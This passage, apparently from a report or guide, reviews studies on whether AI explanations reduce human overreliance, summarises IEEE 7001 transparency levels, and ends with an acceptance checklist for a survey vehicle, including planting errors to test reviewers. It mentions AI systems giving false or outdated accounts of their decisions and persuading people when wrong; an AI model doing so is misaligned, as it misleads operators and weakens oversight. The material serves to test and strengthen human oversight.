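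Other experiments had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed an AI's wrong suggestions 66% of the time when they saw only its label and 75% when they also saw written reasoning. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

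The best evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path. The highlighting reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, but made no difference on small and medium ones.

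One explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of trusting it. Solving a large maze is hard, but people could easily check the AI's answer by following its highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In later experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

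This would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Participants who can't solve a chemistry problem can't check an argument about it, so the argument can only persuade them. But Mercado and colleagues' participants could check the agent's plans against messages about the mission. An explanation should therefore come with something the operator can check, such as a camera image or the test output. The maze result is a favourable case because every wrong suggestion came with a visible sign of the error, whereas a controller that misjudges a slope produces a path that looks sound.

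Experience alone may not teach operators when to doubt an account. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. Operators who never learn whether earlier explanations were true are in the same position, so the results of the reruns should go to them as well as to engineers.

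### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

The standard that comes closest to settling these questions for a buyer is IEEE 7001-2021, which covers the transparency of autonomous systems. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it defines measurable, testable levels of transparency separately for each of five groups of stakeholders. A system can therefore score high for one group and low for another, which makes sense because an accident investigator needs records that a passer-by does not.

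Engineers can apply the standard in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment measures the level an existing system reaches. Before a new system is built, a System Transparency Specification sets the levels it must reach. *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists automated driving, assisted-living robots, recommender systems and chatbots for medical diagnosis among the systems the standard covers.

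Such a specification is at least testable, but a level only describes the information that a system provides to a group of people. That information could still be false or make no difference to their decisions. For example, if a level required a vehicle to answer "Why did you do that?" on request, MIRIAM would meet it even with an outdated decision tree.

### An acceptance checklist

The checklist below combines the two tests for the survey vehicle. The thresholds are examples, and an engineer should set the actual values before the first trial. The last item continues after delivery. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's ordinary output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

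| Item | The account fails if |
|---|---|
| Status values | Any reported value differs from a separate measurement by more than the agreed tolerance |
| Planted causes | Any of 59 different trials, decoys included, produces a false explanation |
| Specific answers | The account names a specific cause in fewer than 90% of those trials |
| Late states | Fewer than 20 of the 59 trials start from a state near the end of a full-length run |
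| Missing records | The software states a definite reason after the engineer has deleted the decision trace |
| Prediction | The 95% interval for the operators' gain in accuracy, compared with the same facts alone, includes zero |
| Planted faults | Operators find fewer faults with the account than without it |
| Sound runs | Operators stop more sound runs with the account than without it |
| Time | More than one operator in ten needs longer than 55 seconds to judge an ascent |
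| Confidence | Operators who miss a fault are more confident with the account than without it |
| Version | The software or settings in service differ from the ones in the trials |
| In service | The operator misses a planted error, or reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same |
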